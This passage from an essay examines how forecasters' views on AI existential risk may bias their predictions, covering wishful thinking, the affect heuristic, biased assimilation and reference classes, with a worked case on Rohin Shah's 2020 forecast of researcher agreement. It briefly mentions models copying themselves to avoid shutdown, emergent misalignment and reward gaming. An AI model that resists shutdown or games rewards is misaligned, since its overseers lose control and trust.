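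Suppose Tomas thinks the right probability for some alarming result is equally likely to be anywhere from 10% to 30%. His best estimate is 20%. But if he considers each point of underestimation four times as bad as each point of overestimation, he should raise his answer to 26%, where an overestimate is four times as likely as an underestimate.

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, tested the effect by showing people probabilities in a picture. Participants judged a controllable event more likely when its consequences were extremely bad than when they were fairly neutral. Harris's doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (2009), reports seven such studies. The effect appeared only when human action could still influence the event. That supports Weber's explanation, because a cautious estimate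 is useful only if someone can act on it. It also counts against a general tendency to think that bad things are likely.

Some apparent examples of the effect have simpler explanations. Harris discusses radiographers who overestimated the chance that a growth was a malignant tumour. Malignant tumours are uncommon, and people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events whether or not they are frightening. Many alarming results in AI research are also rare, so a forecaster may overestimate their probability for the same reason.

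Asymmetric loss could still make a risk pessimist overstate the chance of such results. Tomas may believe that a missed warning could contribute to human extinction, while a false alarm would waste a few weeks of work. Developers can also act on a warning, so this case meets the condition under which Harris found the effect. No one has tested whether the effect carries over from pictures to forecasts about research. A risk optimist who thought false alarms would delay useful technology might consider them worse than missed warnings and lower their forecasts as a result.

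It can be sensible to take precautions against a danger that has only a 20% chance of being real. But if Tomas reports 26% instead of 20% out of caution, and a funder then allows for how bad it would be to miss the danger, they will count the same caution twice.

### A model of wishful belief

*Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (Burgh and Melo, 2024) treats wishful thinking as a trade-off. A person starts with the probability that the evidence supports and settles on a belief that may differ from it. A hopeful belief is pleasant to hold, but the model penalizes moving away from the evidence. *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (Augias and Barreto, 2022) uses a similar model and describes this penalty as the mental work of forgetting inconvenient facts, avoiding information or inventing a story that supports the preferred belief.

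For a yes-or-no outcome, let *u* be how much more pleasant it is to expect "yes" than "no", and let *δ* set the cost of distorting the belief. With a common measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the person chooses the *p* that maximises

*pu* − *δ*[*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))].

The first term is the comfort of the belief and the second is the cost of the distortion. Setting the derivative to zero gives

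*p*/(1 − *p*) = e^(*u*/*δ*) × *q*/(1 − *q*).

The wish therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. Suppose the evidence gives a safety method a 60% chance of passing a test, and Ines hopes that it will. If *u* is 1 and *δ* is 2, her odds rise by a factor of about 1.65, from 1.5 to 2.47, and she ends up believing that the method has a 71% chance. More optimistic beliefs would be more comfortable, but not by enough to cover their cost:

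| Belief that the method will pass | Comfort gained | Cost of distortion | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 71% | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.15 |

The same wish has less effect when the evidence is clearer. It would raise a 95% chance to only about 97%. This matches the football studies, where the bias was largest in close games.

Someone who hoped just as strongly that the method would fail would put its chance of passing at 48%. A forecaster who wanted it to pass but was guarding against false reassurance could give the same number. Augias and Barreto point out that reversing the model describes a person who distrusts their own estimate and prepares for the worst, and who therefore ends up with overcautious beliefs.

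For extinction, *u* could be much larger. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% chance of catastrophe, and the dread of it is six times as strong as Ines's wish about the test. With the same *δ*, a wishful person would put the chance at about 0.3%, and a person preparing for the worst would put it at about 51%. Nobody has measured *u* or *δ* for beliefs about AI, so these numbers only illustrate how the model works.

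Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people let their wishes influence their judgments less when they expect to find out whether they were right. If so, wishes should distort views of existential risk, which get almost no feedback, more than near-term forecasts. But a distorted view of risk can still affect a near-term forecast, because the rules of probability link the two. With *a* at 67% and *b* at 20%, as in the sceptic's example above, lowering the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.3% would reduce the forecast of bad news by only about two percentage points, while raising it to 51% would increase the forecast by about 22.

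### When a researcher's hopes conflict

The model represents a person's wishes about a result as a single number, but a researcher may have reasons to want both outcomes. If the safety method passes, Tomas will be relieved, because he doesn't want a catastrophe. If it fails, that will support what he has argued for years, and may also bring him a publication and a grant. If the relief is worth 2 to him and the vindication 3, then *u* is −1 and he will put the chance of a pass at 48%. Another risk pessimist, who has never argued about AI in public, might value the relief at 2 and the vindication at 1, and would say 71%. Both have the same evidence and the same risk view, but their wishes bias them in opposite directions.

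The same can happen to risk optimists. A pass would bring Ines both relief and vindication, unless her job were to find faults in the method. In that case, a failure would show that she was good at her job.

The bias is harder to detect when people who share a view of existential risk hope for different results. If half of a group of risk pessimists hoped for alarming results and half dreaded them, their errors could cancel out. Their risk views would then not predict the group's errors, even though every member was biased. A study could avoid this problem by asking forecasters which result they would welcome, much as Massey and colleagues asked some of the fans each week how much they wanted their team to win.

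Even then, wanting an outcome could bias a forecast in either direction. Krizan and Windschitl list nine ways it might change how likely the outcome seems, and five of them can make it seem less likely. For example, some people expect the worst so that they won't be disappointed, and others notice every flaw in something they badly want to succeed. Ines may hate the idea of METR reporting that a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown, but that alone does not show that her 10% is too low.

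## How a general attitude shapes the reading of evidence

Ines's 10% could be too low even if she had no preference about what METR reported. She thinks well of AI in general, and a general attitude can change how a person weighs evidence and which past cases they compare it with. This differs from desirability bias, which involves hoping for a particular result.

### One feeling about a whole technology

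The more useful people think a technology is, the safer they tend to think it is. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) explains this by the *affect heuristic*, a shortcut in which people judge both risks and benefits from their overall good or bad feeling about something instead of working out each separately. Someone who likes nuclear power will therefore rate its risks low and its benefits high. In reality, risks and benefits probably tend to rise together, since societies usually ban things that are both dangerous and useless.

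If people use this shortcut, they should use it more when they have little time to think. Finucane and colleagues asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and air travel, and gave about half the students five seconds for each rating. Across students, the correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings averaged −0.37 with the time limit and −0.12 without it. Within each student's ratings, the difference was smaller (−0.45 with the limit and −0.33 without it) and could more easily be due to chance.

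In a second experiment, 213 American students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives before and after reading a short passage about each. One passage described nuclear power's good safety record without mentioning its benefits. Its readers lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale and also raised their average rating of the benefits from 5.25 to 6.02. Many students did not respond this way. The passages shifted the intended rating in only half of cases, and in those cases the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time and in the opposite direction 23%.

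Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people. Reading that a technology was risky lowered ratings of its benefits by about one point, and reading that it was safe raised them by 0.74. Reading that it was beneficial lowered ratings of its risk by 0.62, but reading that it had few benefits did not make it seem riskier. Efendic and colleagues caution that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the effect. People may instead take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

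Judgements of AI show a similar pattern. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about possible developments in the next ten years, such as AI creating many jobs or coming to see humans as a threat. People who rated the developments as riskier on average tended to rate them as less beneficial, with a correlation of −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts. Experts who saw more benefit in the developments also thought them more likely to happen (a correlation of 0.40), but their ratings of risk had no clear relation to likelihood.

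A general liking for AI could explain these correlations, but so could the survey's design. Each person rated a random 15 of the 71 developments, so someone who happened to get a pleasant set would report high benefits and low risks even without any general feeling about AI. The causation may also run the other way, with some experts liking AI because they expect it to achieve a lot.

Some link between risk and benefit is justified, because a model that reliably follows instructions is both more useful and less dangerous. The shortcut leads to bias when the news doesn't connect the two in this way. Suppose Ines reads that an AI has designed a new antibiotic, and then lowers her forecast that METR will report a model that can copy itself and avoid shutdown. The antibiotic is evidence of greater ability, so it should either raise her forecast or leave it unchanged. Tomas would make the same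 kind of mistake if he read that an AI company had broken copyright law and became more confident that its monitoring method would fail. An experimenter could test for this bias by showing forecasters good or bad news about AI that is irrelevant to safety and checking whether their safety forecasts change.

### Testing unwelcome evidence harder

*Biased assimilation* means accepting evidence that supports one's view at face value while searching for faults in evidence against it. The standard demonstration is the death-penalty experiment in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). In it, 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty, all students at Stanford, read about two invented studies, one after the other. For each study, they first read a card giving only the result, then a description of the methods with criticisms and replies. Jern and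 colleagues later showed that the participants' responses could be rational.

Supporters rated the quality of the study that found a deterrent effect at 1.5 on a scale from −8 to 8, and the other study at −1.6. Opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3. The experimenters varied which research method went with which result, so a difference in quality between the methods can't explain these ratings.

The cards that gave only the results moved both groups towards whatever the study had found. The groups moved apart after they read the details, when they had something to criticise. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, observed this process more directly. People spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs and tried harder to refute them, and so judged them weaker.

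The conclusion could be biased even if every one of those criticisms is correct. Suppose Ines reads ten equally good studies of a safety method, five reporting success and five reporting failure. A close reading has a 60% chance of finding a flaw serious enough to set a study aside, and a quick reading has a 20% chance. If she reads the failures closely and the successes quickly, she will on average keep four successes and two failures, and conclude that the method works two times in three. If she read all ten closely, she would on average keep two of each.

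It is reasonable, up to a point, for her to be more suspicious of a surprising result. If she already has good evidence that the method works, a study reporting failure is more likely to contain a mistake. But if she discards the study for that reason and then cites the remaining studies as new support for the method, she counts her original opinion twice.

Scientific training does not remove the habit. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found that scientists rated research reports more highly when the findings agreed with their beliefs. In one of the two studies, parapsychologists and sceptics evaluated an invented experiment on extrasensory perception. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom 38% and 30% respectively replied,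 and the effect was if anything stronger among the sceptics. *Publication Prejudices* describes a similar test of 75 journal reviewers, who received manuscripts with identical procedures but different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts that contradicted their theories. Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, found that prior beliefs influenced psychologists' ratings of invented findings more than students'.

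### Do beliefs still follow the evidence?

People can rate a study as poor and still change their minds because of it. Lord and colleagues relied on participants' own reports of how far their views had moved, and had no control group for comparison. Guess and Coppock (2020) provided that comparison in *Does Counter-attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, through an experiment in which 686 people read different combinations of studies for and against a deterrent effect.

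Among the 118 people who read one study of each kind, the results closely matched those from 1979, including the lopsided ratings of study quality. But the comparison between randomly assigned groups showed no sign that evidence backfired. The figures in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* imply that replacing two studies against deterrence with two in favour would raise support for the death penalty by 0.68 points among its supporters and 0.23 among its opponents. The opponents' figure combines two estimates that were each indistinguishable from zero, so opponents may not have moved at all, but they did not clearly move against the evidence. Guess and Coppock add that no replication has found polarization when it measured opinions before and after the reading instead of asking people how much they had changed.

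*Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* calls polarization a "real but infrequent" result of reading mixed evidence. For *Confronting Core Issues*, researchers used GPT-3 to write arguments against the political positions that each participant cared about most. Participants' views became more extreme only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

Researchers have also studied this directly in scientists, by tracking psychologists' beliefs through four large replication projects. The psychologists changed their minds about as much as they had said they would, and they did not become more critical of replications that contradicted their beliefs. However, they changed their minds less than a Bayesian calculation would imply for someone who trusted the results.

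Biased assimilation is therefore more likely to make a forecaster update too little than to make them update in the wrong direction. If a safety method fails a test that Ines expected it to pass, she may criticize the test and still lower her next forecast, but by too little. Her forecasts would then stay too high for as long as the bad results kept coming, and the bias would be hard to see in any single forecast.

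### One result, two readings

In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. One participant in an online discussion among people who work on AI safety said they would have predicted exactly this five years earlier, because they had always expected training to generalise in strange ways. They thought a model might end up valuing its own reward signal, some odd moral principle or predicting text accurately, and that nobody could say in advance which.

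Another participant thought the result should change people's minds. The misbehaving models acted like cartoon villains, which humans can easily recognise, rather than like something alien. Their behaviour seemed to come from malicious characters in their training text, and a few good examples reversed it. The first participant replied that this was the wrong lesson. More strange results would follow, and the important point was how badly people predicted them.

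Some invented numbers show how both could be partly right. Suppose that, on the first participant's view, twenty kinds of strange behaviour are equally likely, so the chance of a model acting like a cartoon villain is 5%. Suppose also that the chance is 30% if models imitate characters from their training text, and 1% if training generalises as developers intend. Observing that behaviour then favours the first participant's view over the developers' hopes by five to one, but favours the imitation view over the first participant's by six to one. A pessimist who makes only the first comparison will feel vindicated, and an optimist who makes only the second will feel that the pessimists were wrong.

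A forecast as broad as "something strange will happen" is easy to confirm, so it earns little credit when it comes true. The same goes for an optimist's prediction that "developers will find problems and fix them", since almost any published fault can count as a problem that developers found. People can also misremember what they expected, which makes this worse. In an exchange about whether models had turned out better behaved than people expected in 2022, one participant at first resisted the idea but came to accept that the evidence counted against some views from that time. They noticed how easy it was to feel that they had always held their present view. The other participant estimated the update at about one bit, or a doubling of the odds. A written forecast with probabilities for several specific results would have shown what each of them had expected.

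### One comparison for every question

A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to judge a new one. Suppose Ines and Tomas are forecasting whether a new monitoring method will pass its first outside test. Ines compares it with ordinary software tools and finds that 70% of those pass. Tomas compares it with security measures against clever opponents and finds that 20% of those pass. Both figures could be accurate, but Ines and Tomas disagree about which group the method belongs to. A forecaster who gave the two comparisons equal weight would estimate a 45% chance of passing.

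People seem to choose one comparison for AI as a whole rather than a new one for each question. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs. In one, experts see AI as a controllable tool, comparable to other software. Those who thought that future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that people could always turn them off and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. In the other cluster, experts see future AI as an agent, more like a species than a tool, that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

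Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar divide between sceptics who started from the assumption that the world changes slowly and concerned participants who started from the tendency of smarter species to displace others. Neither starting point is much help in predicting the result of next year's monitoring test, but either could still affect the forecast if the forecaster applies it to every question.

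The clusters may partly reflect differences in knowledge as well as attitude. Of Field's experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and gain resources. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. The sample is also weak, because only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and the safety researchers, about ten in all, came mostly from a single fellowship programme.

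Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) gives the best-known evidence that relying on one idea harms accuracy. Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's labels to distinguish *hedgehogs*, who apply one big idea everywhere, from *foxes*, who draw on many ideas and are more willing to admit exceptions. The foxes made better forecasts. The hedgehogs did particularly badly on long-range questions within their own speciality, where they knew enough to explain away whatever didn't fit.

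A hedgehog's errors also tend to be in the same direction. If Ines uses the software comparison to answer fifty questions about safety methods, and the comparison is a poor one, most of her forecasts will be too high. A fox who chose a comparison for each question would also make mistakes, but some forecasts would be too high and others too low. Tomas's errors will also tend to be in one direction if he treats every experiment as a contest with a clever opponent.

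Always comparing AI to the same thing isn't necessarily a sign of risk-view bias. If Ines decided years ago, after studying the matter, that AI resembles other software, that belief is a common cause of her risk view and her forecasts, even if it is mistaken. It would be bias if she chose the comparison because of her risk view. One sign would be that she switched comparisons whenever the current one gave an uncomfortable answer. Ordinary software gets its faults fixed, which suits a risk optimist, but it also has a great many faults. If Ines uses the comparison to predict that a safety method will work, she should also use it to predict how many serious faults testers will report.

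People sometimes defend a default assumption by calling it conservative. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2001 that the word has two opposite meanings for someone planning a toll bridge. A conservative planner would assume half as many drivers as expected when estimating revenue, but ten times as many when engineering the bridge. A forecaster who assumes little change because that sounds cautious, or assumes the worst because that is safer, is not estimating a probability.

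### Answering as one's side would

A forecaster may also give the answer that fits their group, even without knowing what the group thinks. *Party over Policy* (Cohen, 2003) explains that people who don't know their group's position may estimate what someone with their values ought to believe. Cohen was writing about political attitudes, but people can do the same with factual questions.

In American surveys, Democrats and Republicans give different answers to factual questions such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock and colleagues offered some respondents a small payment for each correct answer, which cut the gap between the parties by more than half. Paying people a little for admitting they didn't know cut it further. Many respondents had apparently been supporting their side, or guessing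 in its favour, without firmly believing what they said. However, Simmons and Massey found that a prize ten times as large barely reduced bias among football fans.

Politics may influence professionals' judgments even when they have money and careers at stake. In *Partisan Professionals* (2021), Elisabeth Kempf and Margarita Tsoutsoura matched credit-rating analysts, who judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, to their party registrations. Analysts who didn't belong to the president's party were more likely to lower a company's rating than colleagues who rated the same company in the same quarter, so the companies' finances can't explain the difference.

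Economic forecasters show a similar pattern. Benjamin Kay, Aeimit Lakdawala and Jane Ryngaert, in *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2025), found that Republican forecasters predicted faster growth than Democratic ones when a Republican was president, and were less accurate at those times. They found no such difference in forecasts of inflation or unemployment. They suggest that growth is harder to predict, so forecasters' prior beliefs have more influence on their forecasts. The results of safety experiments are probably harder to predict than any of these.

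Field describes online debate about existential risk as increasingly "tribal", with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults. Suppose a survey will ask AI researchers next year whether alignment is an important problem. Someone who considers the worried camp a fringe might forecast that few will say yes, to avoid conceding that serious people agree with the other side. A member of the worried camp might forecast a high share to show that the field is starting to agree with them. A researcher could test whether such people believe their forecasts by offering some of them a reward for accuracy and seeing whether this narrows the gap between the two camps' forecasts. Even if the gap stayed the same, loyalty might still have shaped what they believed.

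These groups don't correspond closely to views about risk. Some risk optimists want AI to develop as fast as possible, and others think claims about AI are exaggerated, including claims about what the models can do. Both might dismiss a warning from a safety laboratory, but they would disagree about next year's benchmark scores.

### Predicted directions for a risk optimist

The table shows which way each mechanism would push a risk optimist's forecast, compared with what the same person would forecast without it. The entries are inferences from the experiments above, none of which tested forecasts of AI research.

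| Mechanism | Capability scores | Success of safety methods | Discovery of harmful behaviour | Researchers' acceptance of safety concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affect heuristic, in someone who likes AI | Up for useful abilities, unclear for dangerous ones | Up | Down | Unclear |
| Biased assimilation | Unclear | Up | Down | Down, if they assume others find the arguments as weak as they do |
| Comparison with ordinary, slowly changing technology | Down | Up | Unclear | Down if concern is growing, up if it is fading |
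| Group loyalty | Up among enthusiasts, down among those who think AI is overhyped | Up among enthusiasts, unclear among those who think AI is overhyped | Down | Down |

Biased assimilation could raise Ines's forecast of capability scores, since she expects fast progress, and lower the forecast of a risk optimist who expects slow progress. Comparing AI with ordinary technology is ambiguous about harmful behaviour, because ordinary technology has many faults but few disasters. The forecast may depend on whether the question covers any harmful behaviour or only severe cases. The affect heuristic gives no clear prediction about researchers' opinions, because someone can like AI without having any feeling about the people who study it.

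For a risk pessimist who dislikes AI, most of the entries for safety methods and harmful behaviour would be reversed. The capability entries are harder to predict, because someone who compares AI with a new species may expect high scores, while someone who dislikes AI may expect low ones, thinking it both dangerous and useless.

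## A worked case: when will AI researchers accept safety concerns?

Few forecasters write down how they reached each number. Rohin Shah, then an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, did so in July 2020. The research organisation Ought published his forecast in *Competition* (2020) and offered two $200 prizes, one for predicting how he would revise it and one for a comment that helped change his mind.

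### The question

Shah asked when at least half of the top researchers working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, would agree with safety concerns. He imagined talking each year to the 1,000 best-paid AI researchers in industry and the 1,000 most cited in universities, and answering three questions about each of them:

1. Is their work related to AGI?
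2. Do they broadly understand the safety community's main concerns?
3. Do they agree that at least one of these problems is still unsolved, and that nobody should build superintelligent AGI until someone solves it?

The forecast is about when half of the researchers who get a "yes" to the first question will also get a "yes" to the other two. The second question is demanding because, in 2020, a researcher had to understand instrumental convergence, the difficulty of teaching an AI what people value, and reward gaming, in which an AI earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. If the share never reaches half, the forecast question resolves as "after 2100".

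Shah chose this question because he thought safety plans depended on the answer. A company will accept the drawbacks of a safer method only if its decision-makers believe the danger is real, and he expected them to take their opinions from senior researchers. He thought governments would probably defer to prestigious experts too.

### Where a risk view could enter

Shah spent about 30 minutes on his first forecast. He expected AI to reach roughly human-level reasoning in about 20 years. He thought a *warning shot*, a failure alarming enough to make people take the danger seriously, would come a few years earlier. He expected concern to then take 1 to 10 years to spread through the field. His median estimate for when researchers would agree, if they ever did, was therefore also about 20 years.

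| Step | Shah's figure | How a risk view could enter |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches roughly human-level reasoning | Median of 20 years | Hardly at all, since this is about speed |
| No warning shot comes in time | 10% | Higher for someone who expects AI to become dangerous suddenly, or to stay harmless |
| Researchers ignore the warning or never reach agreement | 15% | Higher for someone who doubts that the field will face up to danger |
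| Agreement comes, but only after 2100 | 10% | Hardly at all, since this is mostly about slow progress |
| Total for "after 2100 or never" | 35% | Includes worlds where AI causes extinction first |

He gave about a 35% chance of agreement within 20 years and a 30% chance of agreement between then and 2100. He gave only a 0.1% chance that most of these researchers already agreed.

Shah was a risk optimist by the standards of his field. In August 2019, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he gave a very rough 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who focus on the long-term future. His main reason was that he expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems would fail in small ways first and researchers would fix the underlying faults. In January 2020, in *Why AI risk might be solved*, he wrote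 that most of his optimism came from believing that the arguments for AI risk had gaps and that "we'll get warning signs that the ML [machine learning] community won't ignore".

The second belief is also the core of his forecast about researchers, so his risk view and his forecast have a common cause. His numbers are also consistent with each other. Shah told AI Impacts he would put the chance of doom at around 70% if AI went from below human level to far above it within about a week. An overall risk of 10% then implies at most a 14% chance of such an abrupt takeoff, which is close to the 10% chance he later gave of no warning shot coming in time.

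Suppose another forecaster gives abrupt takeoff a 50% chance, assumes it would come without warning, and otherwise follows Shah's reasoning. This person should put the risk of extinction at 35% or more. They should also put "after 2100 or never" at about 64%, compared with Shah's 35%. The 29-point gap would come entirely from a disagreement about takeoff, with no bias on either side.

The forecast could also affect Shah's view of the risk. He wrote that he would worry more if AI was dangerous and people still disagreed about the danger when powerful systems arrived. If he had expected researchers to stay unconvinced, he would have had a reason to be less optimistic about avoiding extinction.

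This case shows where bias could enter, but not that Shah was biased. Someone reasoning well from a belief in gradual progress could have written the same notes. The step about how researchers respond leaves the most room for bias, because Shah had little evidence for it. He gave two examples of ideas that had spread quickly, the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and research on whether AI systems treat people fairly, and said he would have liked more.

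The fairness example supports Shah's forecast less well than it first seems to. Shah pointed out to AI Impacts that once people noticed unfair systems, a great deal of research followed. He added that developers had kept deploying those systems, which he thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. A risk pessimist could cite the same history as evidence that researchers will study a problem without holding back the systems that have it, and the third part of Shah's test requires researchers to favour holding back.

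### Two opposite ways to reach "never"

Under Shah's rule, the question resolves as "after 2100" if superintelligent AI kills everyone before half the researchers agree, or if the AI turns out to be perfectly benevolent and everyone realises there was nothing to worry about. A forecaster's view of the risk therefore affects their forecast even if it doesn't affect what they think of researchers.

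Ines, the risk optimist from earlier sections, might give a 0.5% chance to extinction before researchers agree, and 35% to a future in which developers fix faults so easily that most researchers never see a reason to delay superintelligence. Tomas, the pessimist, might give 30% to extinction and 5% to the future with easy fixes. If these are the only ways they expect agreement to fail, both will put "after 2100 or never" at about 35%. The effects of their opposite views on risk cancel out in the totals, so a study that compared only the totals would not detect them.

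### Rachbach's five reasons

Benjamin Rachbach, who worked at Ought and so couldn't win a prize, listed five overlapping reasons why researchers might not reach agreement by 2100:

| Reason | Probability |
|---|---|
| A global catastrophe means that people are no longer thinking about AI safety | 50% |
| Agreement comes after 2100 | 5% |
| AGI succeeds without agreement | 30% |
| A huge shift makes the concerns irrelevant, such as a focus on some other technology | 10% |
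| Some other reason | 20% |

These add up to 115%, so the total has to allow for overlap. One simple way is to treat the reasons as independent, which Rachbach did not do. The chance that none of them applies is then 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 24%, which leaves about a 76% chance that researchers will not agree by 2100.

Shah replied that he would put the risk of this kind of catastrophe much lower, at roughly 10%. Changing only that number lowers the forecast of researchers' opinions by 19 points, to 57%, with no change in the assumptions about the researchers.

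The formula for the justified difference gives the same result. A catastrophe would settle the question, so *a* is 100%. The other four reasons together have a 52% chance of settling it, so *b* is 52%. The two people's probabilities of catastrophe differ by 40 points, and multiplying that by *a* − *b*, or 0.48, gives about 19 points. If the question had excluded worlds with a catastrophe, both people would have answered 52%.

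The substitution is not quite fair to Shah or Rachbach, because Shah's 10% covered only catastrophes before anyone develops AGI, while Rachbach's 50% had no such limit and could include a catastrophe caused by AI. Adding a separate 10% for extinction caused by AI, in line with Shah's 2019 estimate, would raise the total from 57% to 61%. Rachbach's 50% is also not a p(doom), since a nuclear war or a pandemic could stop people thinking about AI safety too.

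Rachbach's own total was 60%, well below 76%. Overlap between the reasons could explain some of the difference, but the two largest can hardly overlap, because AGI is unlikely to succeed if civilisation collapses before researchers agree. If those two outcomes never occur together, they alone add up to 80%. Rachbach probably judged the total by feel instead of calculating it from the parts. A general attitude could influence such a total even if every part were sound, and here the total was less pessimistic than the parts.

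Rachbach also gave a 25% chance that most of these researchers already agreed, far above Shah's 0.1%. Together with the 60%, this implies an 80% chance that they wouldn't agree by 2100 if they didn't already. General pessimism might explain the 80%, but it wouldn't explain the 25%.

### What changed Shah's mind

After reading the comments, Shah raised his probability that most top AGI researchers already agreed from 0.1% to 3%, and his probability of "after 2100 or never" from 35% to 40%. Ought described the new forecast as slightly more optimistic and more uncertain. "Optimistic" here refers to agreement coming sooner, not to existential risk.

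The rise to 3% was partly a correction. Shah had thought his original figure was 1%, and when he saw that it was 0.1%, he agreed it was far too confident. He also moved slightly towards an earlier date because two commenters who knew more AGI researchers than he did thought a majority might already agree. Another commenter suggested that prominent researchers often get asked about AI safety, which gives them a reason to read about it. Shah hadn't considered this, and it moved him a little in the same direction.

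Ethan Perez made the main argument for a later date. He had found that safety concerns were common among researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it for good results, but almost unknown among those who worked on language. Of the 100 most cited language researchers, he recognised only one as probably sympathetic. Shah called this an important point that he had missed, and lowered his probability of agreement in the next five to ten years.

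Rachbach's list affected the other end of the forecast. Shah thought the 50% was much too high, but he wrote that it had led him to put more probability on "after 2100". So at least part of the change in a forecast about researchers' opinions came from an argument about catastrophe. This was legitimate, because the resolution rule made catastrophe relevant.

The contestants had expected that probability to fall. Perez won the prize for predicting Shah's new forecast partly by lowering the probability less than the others did. Ought hoped that contests like this would eventually save experts work. Shah would study the arguments himself one time in ten and otherwise adopt the readers' prediction of what he would conclude. An accurate prediction would reproduce any bias from Shah's view of risk, because readers would be predicting his judgement rather than the event.

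One commenter warned Shah that "attributing ignorance to the outgroup is a pretty common fallacy", and thought a clear majority of AGI researchers could already talk sensibly about reward gaming. Shah replied that his test also required understanding two other ideas.

The warning applies to both risk optimists and risk pessimists, since either could underestimate the current level of agreement. Both may want to believe that unworried researchers have never heard the arguments. For a pessimist, this would mean that the researchers' lack of worry is no evidence against the arguments. For an optimist, it would mean that the researchers should be easy to persuade once a warning shot comes.

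Shah was less impressed by surveys. One commenter cited Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of 72 people who had attended AGI workshops, 36% of whom thought human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Shah replied that many people think any hugely important technology calls for care, without understanding the specific concerns. The objection is fair, since his test is about understanding. But biased assimilation could also have contributed, because the survey suggested that his estimate was too low. We can't tell whether he would have been as critical of a survey that found little concern.

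### What later surveys suggest

No later survey reproduces Shah's test, but several have covered parts of it. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites a late-2022 survey of 327 language researchers, in which 58% found AGI concerning and 36% thought it could plausibly lead to a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. Perez had reported far less concern two years earlier, but had looked only at the most cited people. Opinions may also have changed quickly, or many of the researchers surveyed may have been worried without knowing the safety community's arguments.

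Concern seems to have grown in the wider field too. One of the commenters in 2020 cited a survey of researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2015. In that survey, 39% said an argument about the dangers of advanced AI pointed to an important problem. Grace and colleagues found that 54% did on a similar question in 2023, but their respondents had just read a summary of the problem, so the answers don't show whether they already understood it.

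Answers to the third part of the test depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey of 475 respondents by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% gave priority to designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Yet 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. These answers are compatible. Shah's test concerns only whether researchers would hold back superintelligent AGI, so someone who opposes a general pause could still pass it.

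A public statement from October 2025 comes closer to Shah's wording. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known AI researchers, signed it. But people chose whether to sign, so the signatures can't show what share of researchers agree.

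O'Donovan and colleagues appear to have found much less concern. In the summer of 2024 they asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and received 3,718 answers. Only 3% of researchers named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use. But this question measures priorities, so a researcher whose greatest worry is fake news could still think that nobody should build superintelligence before solving the alignment problem.

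Together, the surveys suggest that many researchers would pass the third part of the test and that the second is the main obstacle, as Shah and some of the commenters expected. Field's finding that most experts knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence supports this. It is therefore unlikely that most AI researchers would have passed the whole test by 2025. But Shah asked about top researchers whose work relates to AGI, and they may be better informed than the field as a whole.

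Shah now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he still considered catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely, and still expected to notice problems in advance. If a survey found that most top AGI researchers passed his test, it would support his forecast and also his risk view, because it would suggest that the field responds to warnings. A survey that found no majority would be weaker evidence against him, because his first forecast gave agreement a 65% chance by 2100 but only about 35% by 2040.

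## Evidence from forecasting tournaments and surveys

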